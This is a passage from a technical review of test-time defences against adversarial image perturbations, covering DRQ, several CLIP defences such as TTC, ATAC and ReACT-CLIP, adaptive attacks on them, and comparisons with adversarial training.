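| CIFAR-10, Rice (l2 training) | 66.77% | 75.16% | 72.65% |
| CIFAR-10, Hendrycks (no adversarial training) | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-100, Rice (l-infinity training) | 19.01% | 24.19% | 17.79% |

Two claims in the paper's text contradict this table. The text gives the largest improvement as 5.15 points, which is the gain on the Wong network, but the Rice network for CIFAR-10 gained 8.39 points. The text also describes DRQ as always better than the base classifier on adversarially trained networks, but the l2 version lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 1.22 points.

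Schwinn and colleagues used six attacks, four of them from AutoAttack: FAB, Square and two versions of its self-adjusting PGD. They designed the other two to target DRQ. To mislead DRQ, an attacker has to find a wrong class whose confidence stays high throughout a neighbourhood, so both attacks average gradients over several altered copies of the current image. One uses ten copies with random noise, and the other uses four copies, each altered by its own seven-step PGD attack. OptMargin, described earlier, was also designed to find a wrong class that holds throughout a neighbourhood, but its target was the majority vote.

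For the Wong network, the paper also gives the accuracy under each attack separately:

| Attack | No defence | DRQ, l-infinity | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAB | 44.35% | 71.43% | 27.08 |
| Square | 51.22% | 72.28% | 21.06 |
| PGD, scale-free loss | 47.05% | 62.27% | 15.22 |
| PGD, cross-entropy loss | 45.83% | 58.97% | 13.14 |
| Adaptive, random noise | 46.77% | 52.62% | 5.85 |
| Adaptive, inner PGD | 53.59% | 53.73% | 0.14 |
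| All attacks combined | 43.37% | 48.52% | 5.15 |

DRQ gains most against FAB and Square, which tend to stop close to the boundary, and much less against attacks that search for a stable wrong answer. It gains almost nothing on images from the second adaptive attack. That attack is fairly weak against the network itself, so this result is inconclusive, but the trend suggests that a better attack of the same kind could remove more of the gain.

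Schwinn and colleagues state that the two adaptive attacks were the most successful against DRQ in all cases. In the table, this is true for the l-infinity version but not for the l2 version, where the inner-PGD attack left 54.05% accuracy and both standard PGD attacks left less (49.93% and 51.64%).

### Which classifier the attacks targeted

Schwinn and colleagues do not explicitly state whether the six attacks ran against the base classifier or against DRQ, but their wording suggests the base classifier. They write that the adaptive attacks continue after the "baseline model" misclassifies an image, in order to increase confidence in the wrong class. They describe attacks on the whole DRQ procedure separately, in an appendix. The two adaptive attacks therefore seem to search for images that should mislead DRQ, without running DRQ to check.

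Only two attacks clearly targeted the whole defence. One was Square, which Schwinn and colleagues found no more effective on the whole procedure, although they give no figures. The other was an end-to-end version of PGD, for which they replaced the gradient signs in DRQ's inner searches with the gradients themselves, fixed the search radius and differentiated through the whole procedure. With the same number of steps, this attack succeeded on only 0.11 percentage points more images than their adaptive attack. They found that its gradients vanished or exploded, as one would expect with a computation this long, so the attack's small advantage is weak evidence that the defence is robust.

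They also ran three checks for spoiled gradients on the Wong network. Accuracy fell to zero when perturbations could be as large as 32/255. Doubling the number of attack steps lowered DRQ's accuracy from 48.52% to 48.01%, and quadrupling the number lowered it to 47.93%. A thousand random perturbations per image made little difference. These checks are sensible, but if the attacks in the first two ran on the base classifier, the results mainly confirm that the base classifier has usable gradients, which nobody doubted. They don't show how much an attacker could achieve with usable gradients through DRQ.

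BPDA offers a way to get them, and Schwinn and colleagues do not report trying it. Suppose y is the correct class and j is a wrong class that the attacker wants DRQ to return. At each step, the attacker would run DRQ's searches for these two classes, note the points x̂_y and x̂_j where the searches find the worst-case confidences, and move the input in the direction

∇f_j(x̂_j) − ∇f_y(x̂_y)

This raises the worst-case confidence of the wrong class and lowers that of the correct class, the two quantities DRQ compares. Neither adaptive attack accounts for the result of DRQ's search for the correct class.

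BPDA's approximation should be fairly good. In the quantification step, if there is only one worst point, a small shift of the candidate point changes the worst-case confidence as much as it would if the offset to the worst point stayed fixed. The approximation is less certain in the exploration step. If a pixel value of the candidate point is at the limit of the search radius, it moves with the input, as BPDA assumes, but otherwise it may hardly move.

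The computation is feasible. Searching for two classes takes 80 gradient steps, so a 100-step attack would need about 8,000 gradient steps per image, not much more than the attack that defeated Hedge Defense. Only the final check would have to run DRQ on all ten classes.

Hedge Defense lost its entire gain on the Gowal network when Croce and colleagues attacked through the defence, which is a reason to expect such an attack to matter for DRQ too. Wu and colleagues tested Hedge Defense on three of the same CIFAR-10 networks as DRQ, and the gains were similar. Hedge Defense gained 5.42 points on the Wong network, where DRQ gained 5.15, 2.48 on the Gowal network, where DRQ gained 2.90, and 5.00 on the Rice network, where the l2 version of DRQ gained 5.88. Hedge Defense used a twentieth as many gradient steps. DRQ's gains deserve somewhat more trust, because it faced a different set of attacks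 that included two designed with it in mind, but nobody has shown that they would survive an attack through the defence.

### Testing whether an attack is strong enough

When an attack fails, either the classifier is robust or the attack is too weak. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, devised a test to tell these apart. They alter the defended classifier so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then check whether the attack finds it. For each test image, the procedure is:

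1. Draw random points well inside the ball of permitted perturbations, and others exactly on its edge.
2. Run all of them through the network up to its last layer, and record the features.
3. Replace the last layer with a new one that separates the two groups, giving the clean image and the inner points label 0 and the edge points label 1.
4. Check that the new layer separates the groups perfectly. If it does, every edge point is an adversarial example for the clean image.
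5. Run the original attack on this two-class network.

The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and an attack passes with a score of at least 0.95. Zimmermann and colleagues also try about as many random points as the attack makes queries. If random guessing succeeds nearly as often as the attack, the test is too easy to be informative. Using more inner points or moving the boundary closer to the edge points makes it harder.

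Of the original evaluations of 13 published defences, 11 failed the test. Two of the 13 defences had not been broken before, and the test led to successful attacks on both. For one of them, the original attack found the planted examples only 4% of the time. The evaluation code had let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. Fixing this and using more steps raised the rate to 100% and reduced the defence's robust accuracy from 60.15% to 1% or less. The other defence tried to detect attacked images, but its evaluation had used an attack that ignored the detector. An attack on both the classifier and the detector reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

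Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for a sound evaluation. One flawed evaluation passed because its attack was sound but had been given the wrong labels. The attack searched for inputs that changed the network's prediction even when the prediction was already wrong, so it sometimes corrected the mistake. The test cannot detect this error because the altered network always classifies the clean image correctly.

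DRQ would need a modified version of the test. An edge point that fools the two-class network may be in a thin region whose label DRQ overrules, in which case it is not an adversarial example for the defended classifier. Zimmermann and colleagues solved a similar problem with detectors by redrawing edge points until the detector accepted them. For DRQ, one could redraw them until DRQ returned label 1. An attack computed on the base classifier alone might then do badly, since it does not favour points that survive DRQ's searches. Schwinn and colleagues report no such test for DRQ, and neither do Blau and colleagues for TETRA.

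### No independent attack so far

Schwinn and colleagues invited other researchers to design attacks that circumvent DRQ. As of December 2026, no independent group appears to have published such an attack on DRQ or TETRA. This absence is weak evidence that either method is secure, since it may only mean that nobody has tried. Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 defences whose authors had already evaluated them with adaptive attacks. They found that no single strategy worked against all 13, and concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and need careful tuning to each defence.

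Blau and colleagues tested DRQ independently, but their attacks were oblivious to the defence, so the test does not fill this gap. The evidence for either method against informed attackers therefore comes mainly from its authors' own evaluations, and those for TETRA include no attack on the full method.

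## Stability under noise as a warning sign in CLIP

DRQ and TETRA run a separate search for every class, which is slow when there are hundreds of classes. Since 2025, several research groups have built lighter defences for CLIP that measure how much its representation of an image changes under noise or small edits. They mostly use this measurement to decide whether to correct the representation before CLIP chooses a label.

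### How CLIP chooses a label

CLIP consists of two networks, an image encoder f and a text encoder g, trained together on 400 million images and their captions. Each encoder turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that serves as coordinates in a shared space. After training, matching images and captions have embeddings that point in similar directions.

To classify an image x, the user writes a short text t_i for each class, such as "a photo of a dog". CLIP then computes the cosine similarity between the image and each text:

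s_i = f(x) · g(t_i) / (‖f(x)‖ ‖g(t_i)‖)

The similarity is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. CLIP divides the similarities by a temperature, typically 0.01, and applies the softmax function. If two classes have similarities of 0.28 and 0.25, their logits are 28 and 25, so CLIP assigns the first class about 20 times the probability of the second. A small shift in the embedding can therefore reverse a confident answer.

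Users can add or replace classes by changing the texts, without retraining, so researchers call this zero-shot classification. But the original CLIP has almost no resistance to attack. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, measured an average clean accuracy of 61.5% over 16 datasets. PGD with changes of up to 1/255 lowered this to 2.7%, and changes of up to 4/255 lowered it to 0.1%.

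### The test-time counterattack

Xing and colleagues noticed that attacked images were unusually stable under weak noise. They added noise n, with each value drawn uniformly between −ε and ε, and measured how far the embedding moved relative to its length:

τ = ‖f(x + n) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖

With noise of 1/255 or 4/255, this drift ratio was smaller for attacked images than for clean ones, an effect the paper calls false stability. Under stronger noise, drift rose much faster for attacked images than for clean ones. The measurements used 100 images from each dataset.

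Their defence, test-time counterattack (TTC), works as follows:

1. Add random noise of up to 4/255 and compute the drift ratio.
2. If the ratio is at least 0.2, stop and classify the noisy image.
3. Otherwise, start from that noise and use PGD to look for the change δ, of at most 4/255 per value, that maximises ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖.
4. Average the perturbations from all steps, giving later ones more weight, and classify the image with this average added.

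By default the counterattack takes two steps, and the last one gets 87% of the weight. The search uses neither labels nor class texts, so it moves the embedding away from its current position with no information about where the correct class is. This works only if moving away usually brings the embedding back towards the correct class.

The table gives average percentage accuracy on the 16 datasets. Xing and colleagues adapted the other methods to CLIP themselves.

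| Defence | Clean | PGD, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.51 | 2.70 |
| Random noise of 4/255 | 61.61 | 3.86 |
| Anti-Adversary | 57.35 | 12.01 |
| Hedge Defense | 56.62 | 13.81 |
| Averaging over nine flipped and cropped copies | 61.79 | 33.28 |
| TTC | 59.75 | 39.17 |

Against attacks of 4/255, TTC with five steps reached 20.6% on average, and its average clean accuracy fell to 56.0%. The loss of clean accuracy was much larger on some datasets, such as ImageNet, where it fell from 59.7% to 49.4% with two steps and to 34.0% with five. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026), which proposes a newer defence and re-tests TTC on a more accurate CLIP network, found a similar loss on clean ImageNet images, from 68.1% to 54.7%.

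These losses occur because the drift ratios of clean and attacked images overlap. In the 1/255 tests, lowering the threshold to 0.1 kept clean accuracy at 61.5% but reduced accuracy under attack to 18.1%. Raising it to 0.4 gave 44.5% accuracy under attack but only 47.8% on clean images.

Xing and colleagues' explanation for false stability is weaker than their measurements. They approximate the embedding by f(x + n) ≈ f(x) + Jn, where J is the matrix of derivatives. They argue that an attack moves the image to a point where the embedding responds strongly to changes in the attack's direction, while random noise has almost no component in that direction. But if the noise values are independent with variance σ², the embedding's average squared drift is σ² times the sum of the squared entries of J. A strong response in one direction adds to that sum, so by itself it would increase the drift.

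TTC uses the neighbourhood of an image to compute a single number, which determines only whether to run the counterattack, whereas DRQ chooses the label by comparing scores for each class. After a counterattack, CLIP chooses the label in its usual way, by comparing the new image embedding with the text embeddings. The computation hardly grows with the number of classes, but TTC never checks whether the new label is more robust than the old one.

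### Stable under weak noise, fragile under strong noise

DRQ assumes that wrong answers are more fragile than right ones, whereas TTC treats stability as suspicious. Wu and colleagues, who proposed Hedge Defense, also found that attacked images were fragile under small noise, and Xing and colleagues present their own result as the opposite. The choice of attack probably explains much of the difference. The noise that Wu and colleagues added corrected the labels of most images attacked with FAB but none attacked with PGD, the attack used to study false stability. Wu and colleagues also measured changes of label, whereas Xing and colleagues measured how far the embedding moved, and a large movement may leave the label unchanged while a very small one can change it.

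Malik, Naseer and Khan (June 2026) showed in *Beyond False Stability* that the strength of the noise matters too. They measured drift over a wide range of noise levels on eight datasets. Under weak noise, the embeddings of attacked images drifted slightly less than those of clean ones, as in the TTC experiments, but under stronger noise they drifted much further. The same reversal appeared with Gaussian noise and with geometric and colour changes.

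Their defence, drift gating, uses the high-noise end of this pattern. It adds uniform noise of 24/255, measures the distance between the original and noisy embeddings, and intervenes if the distance exceeds 0.85. Otherwise it returns CLIP's answer for the original image. The intervention can be any existing defence. Replacing TTC's rule with this one raised clean accuracy from 61.7% to 73.2%, while accuracy under 100-step PGD at 4/255 was almost unchanged (69.7% to 69.6%). About 90% of clean images passed through unaltered. The attacker in these tests knew CLIP but not the defence. The threshold came from comparing clean and attacked accuracy on the same eight datasets, so the improvement may be slightly overstated.

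Strong noise was surprisingly effective even without a gate. Adding uniform noise of 48/255 to every image raised accuracy under attack from 0.01% to 60.5%. The noise was 12 times as large as the attack. But by the estimate used earlier for DRQ's searches, a random change to the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 pixel image must be about 388 times as large as an optimised one to have the same typical effect. Strong noise therefore probably disrupts the network's response to the perturbation rather than cancelling the perturbation itself.

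These results make DRQ's premise more specific but don't contradict it. DRQ tests a class with an optimised search, whereas false stability is stability under weak random noise. TTC's success shows that an attacked image can be stable under random noise of 4/255 and still lose its wrong label to an optimised change of the same size. Wrong answers produced by ordinary PGD thus appear fragile under optimised changes and strong noise, but not under weak noise. A majority vote over weakly perturbed copies would probably do badly on such images, because most copies would keep the wrong label.

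Drift gating also requires a fragile network. Malik, Naseer and Khan found that the difference between clean and attacked images largely disappears in adversarially trained versions of CLIP. DRQ, by contrast, does best on adversarially trained networks.

### The direction of the shift

*ATAC*, from November 2025, uses the direction in which the embedding moves instead of the distance. It makes five altered copies of the image: a mirror image and rotations by 15 and 30 degrees each way. For each copy it computes the shift d_i from the original embedding, then the average shift d̄, and finally the average cosine similarity between the two:

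τ = (1/5) · Σ_i cos(d_i, d̄)

If all five shifts are identical, τ is 1. If they have equal lengths and are at right angles to one another, τ is 1/√5, or about 0.45. The shifts of clean images tend to scatter, while those of attacked images tend to agree, presumably because each alteration undoes part of the attack. When τ exceeds 0.85, ATAC moves the original embedding by seven times the average shift and classifies the result. (The printed formula defines the shifts with the opposite sign, which would push the embedding further from the altered copies. The description of the method implies the direction given here.)

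ATAC's average accuracy under PGD at 4/255 was 80.9% over 13 datasets, compared with 19.7% for TTC. The attack was again not adapted to the defence. ATAC's average accuracy on clean images was 60.2%, compared with 62.6% for CLIP without a defence. ATAC took 18.4 seconds to classify 1,000 images, slightly less than TTC, while CLIP alone took 3.6 seconds.

On CIFAR-100, ATAC classified 86.3% of attacked images correctly but only 52.7% of clean ones. This is suspicious because an attack should not make images easier to classify. *ATAC* attributes the gap to the perturbation containing information about the correct label. Ordinary PGD is given the true label and pushes the embedding away from it. Reversing that push leads towards the true label, even for images that CLIP would have misclassified without an attack.

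*ATAC* tests this explanation by varying how much the attack depends on the true label. The table gives average percentage accuracy on six datasets.

| Attack, computed on CLIP alone | CLIP | ATAC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD, 4/255 | 0.03 | 81.36 |
| PGD with changes of up to 127.5/255 | 0.00 | 88.74 |
| PGD that stops at the first wrong label | 0.03 | 54.13 |
| PGD that only moves the embedding, without labels | 10.04 | 37.51 |
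| PGD towards a chosen wrong class | 0.21 | 35.44 |

The last three attacks reveal less about the correct label, and ATAC's accuracy fell by 27 to 46 points. Stopping early requires no knowledge of the defence, so 80.9% is too high even as a measure of robustness to oblivious attacks.

ATAC's 88.7% accuracy under the largest attack is an even clearer warning. With changes of up to 127.5/255, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, leaving any classifier to guess. The accuracy therefore shows only that PGD against undefended CLIP is a poor attack on ATAC.

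Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer*, found the same pattern with a similar measure. Their defence alters each image in 31 ways, keeps the 16 versions with the most decisive predictions, which may include the original, and measures how consistently their embeddings shift. If the consistency is high, it moves the embedding further along the average shift. Otherwise, it uses the average embedding. It was also more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. Liu and colleagues conclude that attacks contain information about the true decision boundary. This is probably right, but it also means that these tests partly measure how much of that information an ordinary attack contains.

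### Adjusting the correction to the attack

TTC either runs its counterattack or does not, and the attack's strength has no effect on the size of the correction. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, presented at CVPR 2026, replaces this switch with a gradual weight. Its defence, MAC, makes several altered views of the image and runs a counterattack on all of them. It then alters each view v_i again and measures how far the embedding moves, relative to its original length. This distance d_i, which the paper calls the corruption degree, grew steadily with the strength of the attack on ImageNet. MAC multiplies the counterattack for each view by

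w_i = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d_i − t)/s))

where t is a threshold and s controls how gradual the transition is. At d_i = t, MAC applies half of the counterattack. It applies almost none when d_i is far below t and almost all when d_i is far above it. CLIP's similarities for the resulting views are then averaged. Large movements are the warning sign here, as in drift gating and unlike in TTC.

On Caltech101, a collection of object photographs, MAC had 80.6% accuracy under 100-step PGD at 4/255, and TTC had 26.3%. Under a one-step attack at 1/255, the gap was much smaller, with MAC at 82.0% and TTC at 78.8%. These attacks also targeted CLIP without the defence. The supplement to *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* cautions that the results depend on the choice of alterations, which may not suit specialised images such as medical scans.

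The defence called ReACT-CLIP adjusts its correction using two noise levels. It builds on Defend-CLIP, the method of Brahma and Biswas (2026), in *Defending CLIP via Noise-Induced Feature Dynamics*. In August 2026, Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026), in *ReACT-CLIP*, proposed measuring the embedding's drift under weak and strong Gaussian noise, with standard deviations of about 5 and 13 brightness steps. They then compute the relative increase:

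r = (d_high − d_low) / d_low

This ratio combines the two effects described above. For an attacked image, false stability makes d_low small, and fragility under stronger noise makes d_high large.

Defend-CLIP intervenes when r reaches 0.35, but weakly attacked images often have r values similar to those of clean ones. ReACT-CLIP therefore adds J, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between CLIP's class probabilities for the image and those for a slightly altered copy. J measures how much the two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The defence intervenes when r + J is at least 0.7. This rule left 95.4% of correctly classified clean images unaltered, up from 74.2% with r alone. It flagged 93.2% of images attacked at 1/255 and more than 99.7% of those attacked at 4/255 or above.

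To correct a flagged image, ReACT-CLIP averages the embeddings of ten noisy copies and moves the original embedding twice as far as the distance to this average. The standard deviation of the noise is 0.03 + 0.042r, which is about 0.05 for an image with r = 0.5 and about 0.16 for one with r = 3. Malik, Aremu and colleagues fitted this formula on attacked images from Caltech256, which is also one of their 12 test datasets.

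The table compares the average percentage accuracy of ReACT-CLIP and earlier defences on the 12 datasets under ten-step PGD attacks of different sizes. As before, the attacker knew CLIP's weights but not the defence.

| Defence | Clean | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.52 | 3.40 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| TTC | 62.57 | 32.35 | 23.31 | 9.74 | 5.52 |
| MAC | 66.14 | 23.72 | 33.29 | 18.98 | 8.75 |
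| Defend-CLIP | 62.70 | 47.42 | 46.85 | 28.14 | 10.64 |
| ReACT-CLIP | 65.38 | 58.47 | 61.04 | 59.92 | 59.83 |

MAC did worse against attacks of 1/255 than of 4/255, probably because its weights are small for images that have barely moved. ReACT-CLIP's accuracy hardly changed with the size of the attack.

This comparison avoids one flaw in the ATAC tests. Malik, Aremu and colleagues attacked only the images that CLIP had originally classified correctly and left the others unmodified, so reversing an attack could not correct CLIP's original mistakes. Accuracy that stays near 60% as the attack radius grows is still a bad sign, because a larger radius gives an attacker many more options and removes none. ReACT-CLIP's accuracy remained stable even at 32/255, where DRQ's fell to zero, which suggests that the attack was not finding the images that would fool ReACT-CLIP.

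### When the attacker controls the measurement

All the main results for these defences assume an attacker who has CLIP's weights but ignores the defence. Liu and colleagues argue that this assumption is practical because anyone can download CLIP, whereas a company usually runs its defence privately. An attacker who spreads altered images widely, without knowing which systems will process them, may well optimise them against CLIP alone. Malik, Naseer and Khan add that their gate uses noise only to detect attacks and does not modify the original image when measuring it, but this does not make the gate any harder to evade.

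The argument justifies testing against oblivious attacks, but not calling the result robust accuracy in the sense used for other defences. Several of these methods have public code and use fixed thresholds, so a determined attacker could guess the defence or test against a few likely candidates. Relying on a secret algorithm also violates Kerckhoffs' principle.

*You Don't Protect if You Don't Expect*, presented at ICML 2026, examined six recent test-time defences for CLIP and found that their reported robustness was substantially overestimated. Basic adaptive attacks defeated them. The paper attributes this to a shared weakness. Each defence decides whether to keep or change CLIP's prediction using a measurement that is supposed to distinguish clean images from attacked ones. The paper's own attack, CLIP-MAD (Manipulating Assumed Difference), produces attacked images that no longer show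 the expected difference. It does not need to compute the full gradient through the defence, and it can be combined with existing attacks. In experiments on 13 datasets, it markedly reduced the robustness of a variety of defences.

The weakness is easy to see in general terms. Suppose a defence computes a number m(x) and intervenes when it exceeds a threshold t. An informed attacker can look for a perturbation δ that maximises

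L(x + δ, y) − λ · max(0, m(x + δ) − t)

Here L is CLIP's loss for the correct class y, and λ sets how heavily the attack penalises detection. The formula illustrates the principle and is not CLIP-MAD's own objective. If the search finds a misclassified image with m below t, the defence returns CLIP's wrong answer, however good its correction is. TTC intervenes when drift is low, so the attacker would reverse the penalty and look for an image whose embedding moves enough under weak noise. The wrong label would also have to persist under that noise, because TTC classifies the noisy image.

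The measurements can separate ordinary attacked images from clean ones very well and still fail against a search for misclassified images that avoid detection. A high detection rate on images from PGD, when its objective does not include avoiding detection, does not show that the measurements would catch every misclassified image near the original. DRQ has a related problem because an attacker can search for wide regions of a wrong class. But DRQ at least compares that class with the correct one before returning a label, whereas a gate makes no such comparison after letting an image through.

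Before CLIP-MAD, *ATAC* had tested two adaptive attacks on its own defence and two on TTC. The "Avoid" attack on ATAC is designed to make the shifts less consistent, so that the defence does not intervene, while increasing CLIP's loss. The "Lure" attack makes the shifts more consistent to trigger the correction, and maximises the loss after the correction, averaged over random draws. The corresponding attacks on TTC manipulate the distance between the embeddings of the image and its counterattacked version. The table gives average percentage accuracy on six datasets, at 4/255.

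| Attack | TTC | ATAC |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on CLIP alone | 16.46 | 76.67 |
| Avoid | 2.78 | 24.25 |
| Lure | 1.28 | 7.21 |

Xing and colleagues had also described an adaptive attack on TTC, but they gave no results for it. The attack approximates the counterattack by a single step and maximises the loss after that step.

The Lure attack removed more than 90% of the defence's measured robustness, and a better attack could lower the remaining accuracy further, though *ATAC* describes it as nontrivial. The attacks took about 0.65 seconds per image against ATAC and 0.15 seconds or less against TTC. The paper counts the longer time as an advantage, but neither time is a serious obstacle to an attacker.

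The Lure attack was more effective than the Avoid attack against both defences, so evading the measurement is not always the best way to defeat them. *ATAC* suggests that the two aims of the Avoid attack conflict, because increasing the loss for the correct class tends to make the shifts more consistent. The Lure attack does not have this conflict, because it triggers the correction and steers it towards a wrong class. Improving the gate alone would therefore not be enough to protect ATAC.

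ReACT-CLIP appeared after CLIP-MAD, but its main tests still use attacks on undefended CLIP. Its two measurements may make evasion harder, since an attacker would have to keep r + J below 0.7 while changing the label. However, an attacker can optimise the image against both measurements, averaging over random draws to handle the noise. The most informative experiment would optimise attacks against the complete defence, including the correction applied when r + J exceeds 0.7.

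## Comparison with training a robust network

The defences described above all start from a trained network. An owner who has the training data can instead train a more robust one, and on CIFAR-10 this raises robust accuracy much more than DRQ does. The main reason to prefer a test-time defence is that retraining is impossible or too expensive.

### Five criteria

The table compares adversarial training with DRQ and with randomized smoothing, the certified method described earlier.

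| | Adversarial training | DRQ | Randomized smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Full training set, often with millions of synthetic images | None | Needed for noise training, but not with an off-the-shelf denoiser |
| Computation | High, but only once | 400 gradient steps per CIFAR-10 image | Up to 100,000 forward passes per certificate |
| Clean accuracy | Lower, though the loss has shrunk | Up to about 2 points lower | Lower for larger guaranteed radii |
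| Shifts covered | Mainly attacks like those used in training | Attacks and rotations, corruptions slightly | Any l2 change within the certified radius |
| Testing | Standard attacks by many groups | No independent attack on the full defence | Mathematical proof |

On RobustBench, an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network scores 94.78% on clean images, and the most robust network scores 93.68%. The robust network is much larger, however, and its training used 300 million synthetic images.

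Adversarial training can reduce accuracy under some natural shifts. In an example from Croce and colleagues, an ordinary network correctly classified 74.4% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in heavy artificial fog, while three adversarially trained networks classified 22.0% to 38.8% correctly. Averaged over all corruptions, adversarial training improves accuracy, but training on distorted images improves it more. In the DRQ tests, the Hendrycks network beat the Wong network by 15 points on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but it had no robust accuracy. Schwinn and colleagues note that data augmentation has been largely ineffective at providing robustness to both corruptions and adversarial attacks.

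The last criterion favours certified methods. RobustBench bans randomness and inner optimisation but exempts defences with provable guarantees, because a proof does not depend on the quality of an attack. One small network on the leaderboard, from 2020, has a provable robust accuracy of 32.24%, and AutoAttack lowers its accuracy to 32.64%. Its true robust accuracy therefore lies between these two figures, whereas for an ordinary adversarially trained network, attacks give only the upper limit. The guarantee comes with low accuracy on clean images, of which this network classifies only 44.73% correctly.

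### Starting from the same network

DRQ raised the robust accuracy of the Wong network from 43.4% to 48.5%. The Gowal network reached 61.5% without DRQ, 18 points more than the Wong network. Schwinn and colleagues tested both with the same attacks at the same radius, but the networks differ in three ways:

- **Architecture:** the Wong network is a PreActResNet-18 and the Gowal network a larger WideResNet-28-10.
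- **Data:** the Gowal network had extra training images.
- **Training computation:** the Wong network comes from work on making adversarial training fast, so it is a cheap starting point.

Other leaderboard entries partly separate these factors. The table lists each network by the first author of its source work and gives its percentage accuracy in the leaderboard's own tests.

| Network | Architecture | Extra images | Clean | Robust |
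|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong, 2020 | PreActResNet-18 | none | 83.34 | 43.21 |
| Addepalli, 2022 | ResNet-18 | none | 85.71 | 52.48 |
| Rebuffi, 2021 | PreActResNet-18 | 1 million synthetic | 83.53 | 56.66 |
| Gowal, 2021 | PreActResNet-18 | 100 million synthetic | 87.35 | 58.50 |
| Gowal, 2020 | WideResNet-28-10 | yes | 89.48 | 62.76 |

With almost the same architecture and no extra images, a better training method gained 9 points over the Wong network, nearly twice DRQ's gain. Adding synthetic images brought the total to 15 points. Clean accuracy rose as well, whereas DRQ lowered it by about a point. These gains may have required much longer training, but the leaderboard doesn't list training computation.

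Extra data by itself also raises robust accuracy substantially. Another network from the 2020 Gowal paper, a WideResNet-70-16, has 57.14% robust accuracy without extra images and 65.87% with them.

Larger networks take longer to classify each image, but the increase is small compared with DRQ's. Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Feature Inference*, measured 0.28 milliseconds per image for a PreActResNet-18, 0.38 for a WideResNet-28-10 and 0.86 for a WideResNet-34-10. The two larger networks therefore took 1.4 and 3.1 times as long as the smallest, while DRQ increased classification time by a factor of more than 100.

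Owners without the training data cannot train a more robust network, but if they only need the CIFAR or ImageNet classes, they can download one from RobustBench. DRQ is most useful for a specialised, adversarially trained network whose training data are no longer available. This use is fairly narrow, because most networks have had no adversarial training, and DRQ does little for those.

### When DRQ takes more computation than training

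Suppose a training run makes E passes over n images. For each image it takes k attack steps and one more step to update the weights. DRQ takes s steps per prediction. If every step costs the same, DRQ has used more computation than the training run after

N = E · n · (k + 1) / s

predictions. Singh and colleagues trained their own CIFAR-10 networks for 200 passes over the data with 40-step PGD. With 50,000 training images, this comes to 200 × 50,000 × 41 = 410 million steps. DRQ takes 400 steps per image, so it overtakes this training run after about 1.03 million predictions. A service that classifies ten images a second would reach that number in a little over a day.

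The result depends heavily on the training method and the number of classes. The settings in this table are illustrative assumptions, except for the 40-step run on CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | Attack steps in training | Passes over the data | Training steps | DRQ steps per image | Predictions to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 30 | 3 million | 400 | 7,500 |
| CIFAR-10 | 7 | 200 | 80 million | 400 | 200,000 |
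| CIFAR-10 | 40 | 200 | 410 million | 400 | 1.03 million |
| CIFAR-100 | 40 | 200 | 410 million | 4,000 | 103,000 |
| ImageNet (1.28 million images) | 3 | 100 | 512 million | 40,000 | 12,800 |

Classifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation images once with a full DRQ search would use more computation than this training run. Searching only the top ten classes would allow 1.28 million predictions before the computation matched that of training, but an attacker can exploit that shortcut.

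Kulkarni and Weng give a much higher estimate for training, writing that TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training, takes 150 to 200 times as long as ordinary training. With 200 passes over CIFAR-10, the break-even point would then be 3.75 to 5 million predictions. Their estimate seems too high, since even 40 attack steps per image would make training take only about 41 times as much computation.

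The calculation leaves out failed training runs, the generation of synthetic images and the engineers' time. It also assumes the retrained network has the same architecture. If each step instead took 100 times as much computation as on the small network, and training used 300 million images once each with ten attack steps, training the larger network would save computation over running DRQ on the small one only after about 800 million predictions. DRQ may therefore be a reasonable choice for classifying a few thousand images, but probably not for a busy service.

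Training with less computation would lower these numbers further. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodriguez-Munoz replaces the inner attack of adversarial training with a penalty on the size of the network's input gradients. On ImageNet, this gave 52% robust accuracy, compared with 56% for adversarial training with three-step PGD, and took 60% of the computation.

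### How far adversarial training has come

The network that Mądry and colleagues presented in 2018 has 44.04% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard. The current leader, from 2024, has 73.71%. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) describes larger datasets and models as promising ways to improve robustness, but stresses that scaling takes a lot of compute because attacks are generated throughout training.

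The leading network comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024). In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, they fitted formulas that predict robust accuracy from the size of the network, the amount of training data and the quality of the synthetic images. They found that earlier methods had used more computation than their level of robustness required. The formulas also predict that current techniques would level off near 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, even with unlimited computation and synthetic images statistically indistinguishable from real ones. The 90% figure is a rough estimate because it is extrapolated from networks with much lower robust accuracy, and it does not apply to untried techniques. It still leaves about 16 points for adversarial training to gain, though the computation required would rise rapidly.

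On ImageNet, the highest robust accuracy on the leaderboard in June 2024 was 59.56% at radius 4/255. Swin-L, a large transformer network, achieved this with a clean accuracy of 78.92%.

### Robust Feature Inference

DRQ's cheapest rivals change how a network uses its features and do not search around the input. Robust Feature Inference (RFI), the method of Singh and colleagues, modifies only the last layer, which calculates the logit of each class c as a weighted sum β_cᵀφ(x) of the features φ(x). It works as follows:

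1. Run the training images through the network and collect their features as the columns of a matrix Φ.
2. Find the eigenvectors u_i of ΦΦᵀ/n, where n is the number of images. Each is a direction in the space of features, and its eigenvalue λ_i measures how large the features typically are along it.
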